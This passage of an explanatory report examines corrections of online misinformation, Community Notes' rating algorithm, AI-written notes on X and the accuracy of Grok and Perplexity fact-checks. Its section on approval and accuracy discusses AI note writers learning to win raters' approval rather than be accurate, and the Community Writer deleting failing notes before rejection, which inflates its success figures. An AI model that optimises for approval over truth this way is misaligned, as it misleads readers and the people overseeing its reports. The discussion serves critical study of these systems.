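A third possibility is that the correction started a quarrel, or made people expect one, and left them more inclined to conflict. The rise in toxicity fits this, as do some of the replies. Among users whose bot shared their party, an earlier follow and likes from the bot made them 6.6 percentage points more likely to respond to the correction. Responses that rejected the correction rose by 5.2 points, while positive ones, such as deleting the false tweet, rose by 1.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the gap between those two increases could also be due to chance.

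Sending some corrections as private messages would help to separate these explanations. A private correction should do much less harm if embarrassment is the cause, but nearly as much if people are defending their party. Gentler wording is less promising, since the bots were already polite and *You're definitely wrong, maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that a correction's style makes very little difference.

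The experiment also can't show how people react to a bot they know is a bot, because users thought another person had corrected them. An openly automated reply, such as one from Grok, may be less embarrassing, or more irritating.

### Do corrections strengthen false beliefs?

The idea that corrections backfire comes largely from an experiment that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. As *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes it, participants read a mock news article with a real quotation from President George W. Bush implying that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. Some versions added a correction from an official report that had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons than those who did not.

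Nyhan and Reifler had collected those answers in 2005. When they repeated the test in 2006, the correction moved conservatives towards the truth. According to *Processing political misinformation*, they suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war in the meantime. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The same paper reports two further experiments on political claims, in which belief in the misinformation remained lower after the correction than before it.

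Larger tests have also failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. None of the corrections backfired, even on the kind of divisive political claims most likely to provoke the effect.

*Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* summarises why, according to Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2020), earlier studies might have found backfire where there was none. Most of those studies measured belief with a single question. A person might answer 5 out of 7 one day and 6 the next without changing her mind. If researchers divide participants into small political groups, the average in one group will sometimes rise by chance. Asking several questions about the same belief reduces this noise. Participants may also guess what a study is about and adjust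 their answers accordingly.

Another theory is that corrections backfire because they have to mention the false claim, which makes it more familiar, and people tend to believe familiar claims. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found only one clear demonstration of this effect, in an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered many of the myths as facts. A 2017 study by Pluviano and colleagues also reported the effect, but Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, could not replicate it.

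Most researchers now think corrections rarely backfire. Martel and colleagues write that corrections generally make beliefs more accurate and almost never strengthen false beliefs. Researchers still disagree about how much corrections help. In *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), researchers whose earlier work had found small benefits say they never suggested corrections had no effect.

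These findings are consistent with the Twitter experiment. Most backfire studies ask people privately what they believe, with no followers watching. Someone could accept that the story about the veteran was false, but still resent the stranger who said so and retweet partisan websites afterward.

### What onlookers learn

A public correction of a false story may reach people other than the person who shared it. They have less reason to be embarrassed, and they may learn something even if that person does not.

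Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested user corrections with 3,000 people, split equally between Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. In March 2021, each participant saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six false and three true. A control group saw no comments. A second group saw four of the false posts with a short comment from another user debunking each one. A third group saw the same comments with a link to a news organisation's fact-check and a preview of its headline.

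Participants rated each post's accuracy and their likelihood of sharing it, both on scales from 0 to 3. The table shows the change for false posts compared with the control group.

| | Belief, comment only | Belief, comment with link | Sharing, comment only | Sharing, comment with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| India | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| United Kingdom | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

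A fall of 0.10 is what would happen if one reader in ten moved down one step on the scale. Only the two Indian results for comments with links are statistically significant. But all twelve estimates point in the same direction, which would be a little surprising if the comments did nothing. (It would be more surprising if the estimates were independent, but they come from the same participants and control groups.)

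The British had little room to improve. Without corrections, their average belief in the false posts was only about 0.85 out of 3, compared with nearly 1.5 in Brazil and India.

The comments had no significant effect on belief in true posts, so there is no sign that they made people more sceptical in general. They also had no clear implied truth effect on the two false posts that nobody corrected. The corrections therefore seem to have improved discernment very slightly.

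Altay and colleagues conclude that adding a link is unlikely to make a correction much more effective. Across the three countries, the link lowered belief by a further 0.05 points, which was not significant (p = 0.10). But comments without links lowered it by only about 0.06 points on average, so the data are also compatible with a link nearly doubling a small effect. Participants couldn't click on the links, and longer comments might have worked better.

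Mosleh argues that the Twitter results caution "against encouraging people to go around correcting each other online", according to the University of Exeter's *Twitter experiment finds correcting misinformation makes problem worse*. That seems too strong, because his experiment did not measure what onlookers learned. The corrections also probably helped few onlookers, since few people are likely to read replies to a tweet nearly three months old.

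Suppose instead that 500 people read a correction under a fresh post, and that it affects them as much as the comments affected Brazilians. About 50 of them would move one step towards disbelieving the false claim, though the number would probably be lower in a real feed, where people pay less attention. The person who posted the claim might share slightly worse sources for a day. The benefit seems larger than the harm in this case, although the 500 readers may be the same followers who see the worse retweets. If only a handful of people read the correction, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit.

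## Community Notes and the AI systems that now write them

The MIT team's bots corrected one person at a time, in replies that few others were likely to read. A Community Note on X, formerly Twitter, puts the correction directly under the post once raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. X designed the system for human volunteers but began admitting AI writers in September 2025, and by June 2026 a single AI system was writing 52% of the notes that appeared. There is good evidence that notes make people less likely to share misleading posts and that raters like AI-written notes, but much less evidence that AI-written notes are accurate.

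### How the algorithm chooses notes

Twitter began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and opened it to the public in late 2022. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X says on its help page that its own teams cannot edit the notes.

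The obvious way to choose notes is by vote, and Birdwatch originally selected any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful. That rule favours whichever side turns up in greater numbers, and an organised group can exploit it. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe what Twitter used instead, a model that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

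A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The overall mean reflects how readily contributors in general call notes helpful, and leniency reflects how far one rater departs from that. Viewpoints are positions on a single scale, which the software infers from who agreed with whom on other notes. It isn't given anyone's politics, but the positions closely match political leanings, with negative numbers for the left and positive for the right. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoints is positive, so the model predicts a higher rating. The helpfulness term is the approval that leniency and shared politics don't explain.

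The software chooses values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the model attributes ratings to political viewpoints where it can, and only what remains counts toward the note's helpfulness. A note appears on X if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and fails if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings. In the 2022 version, the software then dropped unreliable raters, such as those who matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, and ran the calculation again.

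Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 while those on the right have +1. Twenty people rate each of two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 18 of 18 | 9 of 12 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 0 of 2 | 6 of 8 |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 90% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
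| Note's helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Appears on X | No | Yes |

For Note A, the model has to predict 1 for raters on the left and 0 for raters on the right. A helpfulness of 0.30 and a viewpoint of −0.5 give exactly that: 0.2 + 0.30 + 0.5 = 1 on the left, and 0.2 + 0.30 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. For Note B, both sides average 0.75, so politics explains nothing and the note's helpfulness is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. Under the old 84% rule, A would have appeared and B would not. (The penalties would lower both scores, but A would stay below 0.40 and B above it.)

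This calculation doesn't measure whether a note is true, so it will show a false note that both sides like and withhold a true one that half the raters resent. Organised groups can also still try to influence the ratings. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) describes a note that refuted an unsupported story about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned "helpful" status in about three hours. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign was responsible, but researchers found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and one other.

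### Effects on readers and on the spread of posts

In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter surveyed 15,935 of its users. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet with a note that the algorithm had scored highly, and others saw the tweet alone. People who saw the note were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. However, the notes had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the tweet was. The researchers speculate that some readers accept that a specific claim is wrong but still feel that the tweet points to a larger truth. Every tweet in the survey was potentially misleading, so the results can't show whether notes also make people doubt true posts.

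Part of the benefit of community notes seems to come from the explanation. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,810 Americans saw 36 posts, some misleading and some not. The misleading posts carried either a note explaining the problem or a bare warning tag from experts or from the community. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more than the tags, and the notes helped them identify misleading posts. Because the community tags were trusted less than the notes, Drolsbach and colleagues attribute the added trust more to the explanation than to faith in ordinary users. This is encouraging for AI writers, since they can provide explanations even though they aren't ordinary users.

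Twitter also ran a randomised test during normal use of the site, showing notes to some people and withholding them from others. Those who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the noted posts than those who didn't.

Observational studies find larger effects. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, compared with a synthetic control, an estimate of how the post would have spread without its note. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) put the fall at 62%. From data on 237,677 posts with proposed notes, they matched posts whose note appeared with similar posts whose note did not, then compared how reposts changed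 in the two groups (difference-in-differences). The reduction grew from 39% in the first hour after a note appeared to 68% in the twelfth.

The matching covered features such as the author's followers and the post's topic, but posts whose notes win approval may still be more obviously false. Even so, a figure above Twitter's 25–34% is plausible, because the randomised test counted each person's reaction separately, whereas a note that everyone can see also reduces how many people see the post through reposts.

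Notes also encourage authors to delete their posts. In the same data, authors deleted 17.3% of posts with a visible note and 9.8% of those without one. After adjustment for other differences, a note roughly doubled the odds of deletion. However, an author may delete a post out of embarrassment and still believe what it said.

### Too few notes, too late

Posts have usually done most of their spreading by the time a note appears. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while posts that eventually got a note took about 6.25 hours on average to receive half of their reposts from the first 36 hours. If the remaining reposts kept halving every 6.25 hours, only about 13% would still be to come after 18.1 hours. Cutting those by 62% would prevent about 8% of all reposts. Later notes also reduced reposts by less, with a 68% reduction for notes that appeared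 four to eight hours after the post and 46% for those that appeared after 20 to 24 hours.

Most notes never appear publicly, and only 10.1% of those in the study did. According to a 2025 article by the news site Indicator, the share peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had dropped to 8.2% by May 2025. Some of the unpublished notes are poor or unnecessary, some get too few ratings, and some resemble Note A. Contributors can see these drafts, but ordinary readers can't. The absence of a note might in theory make a post look more trustworthy, as the absence of a tag did for headlines in the experiments on the implied truth effect, though none of these studies tested that.

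### Angrier replies and persistent authors

A visible note makes the replies to a post slightly more hostile. Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2024), in *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, analysed 2,225,260 replies to 1,841 posts from the first months after the public launch. They looked for a sudden change in tone when the note appeared, assuming that the tone would otherwise have changed smoothly. In the main analysis, which covered the 16 hours on either side of the note's appearance, anger rose by 13.2% and moral outrage, a combination of anger and disgust, rose by 16.0%.

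The changes are small in absolute terms. Software scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how likely it was to express anger, and the average rose from 0.154 to 0.174. Anger rose about equally under political and non-political posts, but disgust rose only under political ones. People who reply after a note appears may differ from those who reply before it, for example because critics have shared the debunked post to mock it.

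The replies mostly attacked the post or its author rather than the label. These attacks may discourage people from posting falsehoods, but they also give the author many angry strangers to resent, which could provoke the kind of reaction that followed the MIT team's corrections.

On average, authors don't react that way to notes. The later study by Chuai and colleagues that found no overall change in corrected users' posts followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. The estimated effect of a first note on how much they posted was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of under 3% either way. However, the quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material, as judged by a GPT model, posted 10.2% more afterwards, and there was weaker evidence that they also posted more misleading content. The difference between these accounts and the rest remained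 after a correction for testing 14 characteristics, so it deserves some attention. The study excluded reposts, where the MIT experiment found its effect.

### How AI writers get in

X's interface for AI writers lets anyone with a verified phone number and email address connect software that proposes notes. Existing contributors have to use a separate account. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe the rules as they stood in June 2026.

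A new AI writer first submits practice notes, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of harassment and abuse. A model trained on past ratings then predicts how well people will receive the notes, based on whether they address the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the practice notes must score above the weakest fifth of notes that have appeared on X, and no more than 30% may score as low as the weakest twentieth. None of these checks establishes whether a note is correct, or even whether its link supports it. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, 32 later published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

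A quota based on each writer's net success rate then limits how many notes they can propose. This rate is the number of recent notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the writer's total number of recent notes. The main version of the calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

| Net success rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 1.4% (the human average) | 5 |
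| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

New AI writers can submit up to ten notes a day, but the limit drops to two if eight of a writer's last ten decided notes were rated unhelpful. This formula doesn't apply to human contributors. If it did, the average contributor would be limited to about five notes a day.

The interface also supplies feeds of posts to write about. It selects the posts based on readers' requests for a note and other signs of doubt, such as replies that ask Grok whether a post is true. The smallest feed had about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000. Writers get access to the larger feeds based on how raters have judged their earlier notes.

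AI writers can't rate notes, so people still decide which ones appear. Raters and readers who open a note's own page see purple text that identifies the note as AI-generated, but the rules don't mention any such text when the note is shown under the post.

### The system that writes half the notes

SpaceXAI itself runs the most prolific AI writer, the Community Writer, which must follow the same rules as other AI writers. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X and draft notes. Several more models reject drafts that look unnecessary, badly sourced or unlikely to win approval. After publication, the software checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

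Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared, and its notes accounted for 55% of all views of visible notes. They received only 22% of ratings, partly because the Community Writer deletes failing notes early. On posts where both it and another writer proposed a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, which should help reduce delays.

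The share of visible Community Notes written by AI rose quickly. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identified eight AI accounts that wrote between 5% and 10% of each day's visible notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026) reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

Human raters can still reject any note, but software now selects the posts for most of the successful notes, writes those notes and determines how long failing ones stay open for rating. X's teams still can't edit notes, though a system the company built now writes about half of the notes readers see.

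### Do raters prefer AI notes?

The most careful comparison of AI and human notes is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). The two MIT researchers built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Of the AI notes, 13% appeared, compared with 18% of the human ones, but this comparison is unfair to the AI writers. They could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible to raters for longer, and the median human note received 51 ratings while the median AI note received 22. The algorithm's penalty pulls a note's helpfulness score towards zero unless there are enough ratings to outweigh it, so a good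 note that arrives late can fail because too few people rated it.

Li and Bakker therefore analysed individual ratings. Among raters in the political centre, human notes scored about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AI notes scored about 0.10 higher. They estimated how this advantage varies with a rater's viewpoint v:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²

The table applies the formula to five viewpoints, with the advantage in hundredths of a point.

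| Rater's viewpoint | −1 (left) | −0.5 | 0 (centre) | +0.5 | +1 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advantage | 0 | +10 | +10 | +1 | −17 |

The advantage shrinks towards both extremes, but much faster on the right. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes do better across the political spectrum, which is true of the average left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning rater. But the advantage among right-leaning raters as a group is only about one hundredth of a point, and the formula suggests that people further to the right prefer human notes. A curve like this is least reliable at its ends, so the −17 shouldn't be taken literally. The pattern still matters because the algorithm rewards notes that both sides like.

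As a further check, the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes, a small but statistically significant difference. With so few ratings per note, hardly any would have appeared (2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human ones). The AI notes had a large advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find, but little or none on posts about AI-generated content.

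*AI Writers on Community Notes* reports much more favourable results. It was published by R Street, a think tank that opposes European-style regulation of content moderation, and covers 31,464 notes written by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. Of these notes, 18.0% appeared publicly, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

Human notes were displayed more often than AI notes in one study and only half as often in the other, probably mainly because the researchers counted different sets of human notes. R Street included every human note on X, many of them on obscure posts that few raters would see, while the AI writers in its study chose from posts that readers had already questioned. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that their AI had also chosen, and 18% of those were displayed, twice the rate for human notes in general. Display rates depend on the choice of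 post and the time of submission as well as the quality of the note.

R Street tries to solve this problem by counting only notes that reached a verdict. On that measure, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human ones. But most notes never reach a verdict, and those that do are not a random sample. The measure leaves out notes that the algorithm held back because only one side liked them. It would also inflate the success rate of any writer that deletes its failing notes before raters can reject them, as the Community Writer does. R Street also estimates that if raters judged 7,040 neglected AI notes, about 6,200 of them would appear. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones raters chose to judge, which seems optimistic.

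The CJR analysis, which covered only the first two months, found that raters judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, but that the AI accounts differed widely. R Street's data show the same variation, with success rates of 32% and 46% for the two weakest accounts and above 86% for the seven busiest. An average over all AI notes therefore depends heavily on which systems are running.

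The AI writers' most common fault is correcting posts that don't need it. When raters marked an AI note unhelpful, 51% said the post didn't need a note, compared with 42% for human notes. In one of R Street's examples, the AI correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

### Approval and accuracy

A serious objection to AI writers is that they may learn what raters like instead of what is true. SpaceXAI trained one version of Grok on what people had previously found helpful, and the models that filter and delete notes also predict approval. The quota gives outside developers a similar incentive. If an operator raises an AI writer's net success rate from 10% to 20% by making its notes vaguer and more agreeable, its limit rises from 50 to 500 notes a day, and its daily surplus of helpful notes over unhelpful ones can grow from 5 to 100.

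Notes that raters approve of are often accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues (2024) in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Raters also reward good sourcing, as the title of *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* indicates. An AI that learns to cite Reuters instead of a partisan blog will probably make fewer mistakes. R Street found that every AI note contained a link, compared with 88% of human notes.

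But the vaccine notes predate the AI writers and cover a subject with many reliable sources. The people who wrote them had not received thousands of rounds of feedback on what wins approval. An AI that has had such feedback could become better at making notes look well sourced, with a neutral tone and respectable links, than at checking whether the source supports the claim. SpaceXAI evidently knows of this danger, since one of the Community Writer's filters compares screenshots of the post and its sources when the post contains a picture or video.

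Raters catch some mistakes. CJR found AI notes from the autumn of 2025 that described Donald Trump as a private citizen or as no longer president, and raters blocked them. Those errors are easy to spot, but a wrong date or a misread statistic behind a plausible link would be much harder to catch, particularly for a volunteer who spends a minute or two on each note.

A rejected note can also do harm. In October 2025, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note wrongly saying that a new MSNBC video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never won approval, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz posted a tweet based on it, which he later deleted. The AI writer eventually posted a correction. By mid-November, it had published 1,143 notes since the start of September and was the programme's top contributor, according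 to Mantzarlis (2025) in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*.

The objection also applies to what AI writers leave out. If true notes on divisive subjects rarely win approval, a system that maximises approval should learn to avoid those subjects. The evidence so far is mixed. R Street found that 15.8% of AI notes on politics appeared, compared with 5.7% of human ones, so AI writers' political notes win approval from both sides more often. But these notes were still less likely to appear than the average AI note, which gives operators some reason to choose easier topics.

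Nearly all the evidence in favour of AI notes, whether from SpaceXAI, R Street, or Li and Bakker, is based on raters' opinions of them. To find out whether AI notes are more accurate than human notes, professional fact-checkers would have to judge a random sample of visible notes of both kinds without knowing who wrote which. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that AI notes are usually accurate, but not that they are more accurate than human notes because raters prefer them. A recurring error in one AI system would matter more than one made by any single volunteer, because it could now affect half the notes on X.

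### Will the volunteers leave?

Indicator has criticised AI note writers for replacing the people who were supposed to make up the community. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the programme, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". He and his co-authors also argue that AI notes add to volunteers' work. Among posts with a visible note in June 2026, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes.

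The 42% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. That may be so, but some of them might have written a good note if the AI had not written one first. A post with only an AI note could be one that nobody else would have covered or one where the AI displaced a volunteer.

Total output is a better guide. The number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, which suggests that AI writers have greatly extended coverage. But if the Community Writer still produced 52% of visible notes in September 2026, everyone else combined produced about 89 for every 100 that appeared a year earlier (0.48 × 186), and some of those 89 came from other AI writers. On these figures, AI writers added far more notes than were lost, but people now write fewer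 visible notes than a year earlier.

AI writers can't be the only reason volunteers stop contributing. According to Indicator, 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still contributing six months later, but only 44% of those who started in late 2024 were. That decline came before X admitted any AI writers, and note submissions had also dropped around the time Grok began answering questions in public threads. R Street found that volunteers still proposed between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, with no clear sign of an exodus. But AI writers were still producing only about an eighth of proposed notes by then, so it was too early to see their full effect on volunteers.

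AI writers could make the decline worse, because people like to see their work published. The research behind Indicator's figures compared contributors whose first note scored just above 0.40 with those who scored just below it. The notes were of nearly equal quality, but only the higher-scoring ones were published, and their writers were 5% more likely to write again. The effect is modest, but if AI notes take most of the available places, many more newcomers will miss out on that encouragement.

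Losing raters would do more damage than losing writers. AI can write notes in place of people, but the system depends on people with different politics to rate those notes, and every additional AI note needs their time. In June 2026, more than half of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for a note to appear. R Street proposes adding AI raters trained to represent different political views, with less weight than human ones. This would shorten the queue, but the AI raters would then be helping to approve notes that other AI systems had written to get good ratings from them.

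## Asking Grok and Perplexity in public threads

X users can ask a chatbot to check a post by replying to it, tagging @grok or @AskPerplexity and typing something like "is this true?" One person's request is enough to get a verdict, whereas a Community Note needs raters' approval before most readers see it. X brought Grok into threads in March 2025. The AI search company Perplexity runs @AskPerplexity.

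Grok and Perplexity give their verdicts in prose, so they can explain or hedge in ways a coloured shield can't. They can also confirm that a post is accurate. Community Notes contributors may write a note defending a post, but X's rules keep it from appearing under the post. But nobody approves a chatbot's answer before it is posted, and a popular post can collect hundreds of answers that contradict each other. Each answer appears under the question that prompted it, so people who don't open the replies miss it.

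Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found in *Grok in the Wild* that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that asked it for a response between August and November 2025. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that the median wait for an answer was 59 seconds in early 2026.

### Who asks, and what they doubt

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

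Other studies put the share higher. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and classed 17.8% of the prompts as attempts to verify something. Mei and colleagues found 21.7% for the autumn. Both teams used an AI model to sort exchanges by purpose, and the three studies cover different months and languages, so much of the gap may come from definitions. Even the lowest share implies heavy use, since Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025.

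Bobek and colleagues describe this use as widespread but shallow, because 76.8% of users asked only once. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers had a random sample of exchanges, not each user's full history, and someone who asked many times could easily appear in it once. If a sample included one exchange in ten, most of the people in it who had asked ten times would still look like one-time users.

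Users who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. But Renault and colleagues found that users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and that both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. Republicans who prefer Grok are therefore not getting ratings that always favor their party.

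People also question accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones, judging by Grok's verdicts. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 queries from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the original posts that users had questioned, and rated 51.4% of them true. The researchers also checked a sample of posts with a Perplexity model. Among the claims it could resolve, the model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is only a rough check, because two AI systems can make the same mistake.

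If the split is about right, a system that only flags falsehoods cannot help half of these doubters. A reliable bot could help them by confirming what is true, which would counteract general scepticism. Some of the doubt is not sincere, however. Wack and Warren classed 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or as containing no question, but removing these queries barely changed the results.

### How often the answers are right

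When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so at least one was wrong. In the remaining third or so, they disagreed more mildly.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The gap looks small, but agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose every claim is simply true or false, each fact-checker is right with probability q, and the bot is right with probability b. If they make their mistakes independently:

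two fact-checkers agree = q² + (1 − q)²

bot and fact-checker agree = bq + (1 − b)(1 − q)

The table uses these formulas to work backwards from agreement to accuracy. Its last row comes from a September 2026 revision of the study, which Wack and Warren cite and which used 188 posts.

| | Bot agrees with fact-checker | Fact-checkers agree with each other | Implied accuracy of bot | Implied accuracy of fact-checkers |
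|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 100 posts | 54.5% | 64.0% | 59% | 76% |
| Perplexity, 100 posts | 57.7% | 64.0% | 65% | 76% |
| Grok-3, 188 posts | 57.9% | 59.3% | 68% | 72% |

The implied accuracies are only illustrative, because real ratings include answers between true and false, and fact-checkers who read the same sources will make some of the same mistakes. But they show that a ten-point gap in agreement can mean a much larger gap in accuracy. They also depend heavily on the sample. In the larger one, Grok-3 came close to the fact-checkers.

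The results also depend on the version of the bot. Most of the requests in the study predate August 2025, when xAI, Grok's developer, released Grok-4 to all X users. In the original comparison, versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The public bot's lower agreement may therefore be due partly to how X deployed it.

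Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that in an earlier version of the same study, the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked misleading. Some of those notes may have been wrong, but probably not enough to explain all of the disagreement.

Readers often can't check the answer themselves. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

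### Two wars in Iran

Breaking news is a harder test than most of these posts because the evidence is still arriving when people ask. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online deception, covers the first days of the June 2025 war. DFRLab identified nearly 130,000 posts that Grok made about the conflict over four days, about half of which dealt with misinformation and verification.

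An AI-generated video that supposedly showed a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv got more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it dared people to check it with Grok, then tagged the bot himself and got a reply calling the video "likely fabricated". Users tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 replies, which contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited writing that was not in the video.

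Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its first known appearance, and 67 replies used it as evidence that the video was fake. The note helped, but a few later replies still treated the footage as real.

Cameron Martel, who led the experiments on warning tags, told Glauser that language models have no body of information about current events. That lack is only part of the problem, because Grok can draw on live news. DFRLab found that Grok cited CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN in replies authenticating another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. The outlets had reported accurately on the conflict, but an accurate report of strikes on a city doesn't establish that a particular video shows them.

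Perplexity's account also made mistakes. NewsGuard found that both it and Grok wrongly confirmed a story that Chinese cargo planes had carried military aid to Iran. But when an old April Fool's joke about an Iranian general resurfaced as news, Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the story, according to DFRLab's review of more than 170 of its replies.

Similar failures occurred in the war that began on 28 February 2026, when a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Grok attributed one video of the aftermath to an attack in Pakistan and then to a 2021 attack in Kabul, both within 24 hours. Later on 1 March, it told some users that the footage was recent and came from Minab. People who trusted the wrong replies would have dismissed evidence of a real strike, rather than believing in one that never happened, as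 with the airport video.

ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which Grok gave wrong dates and places, confused real footage with AI-generated material, and answered differently depending on the language of the question. ASL19 runs Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site. Its later analysis, *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, is more positive about Grok. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had cited Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, including in replies that correctly identified footage as coming from Minab. ASL19 concludes that Grok does better when it can find professional fact-checks. The airport note is consistent with this, but ASL19 looked only at replies that mentioned its own site, so it had no comparison group.

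Newer tests of chatbots outside X suggest that they handle familiar propaganda well and fresh claims less well. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact logged 39 major errors in five months when it asked chatbots about claims then circulating online. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often after Full Fact had published an article they could cite. The 39 errors don't give an error rate without the total number of questions.

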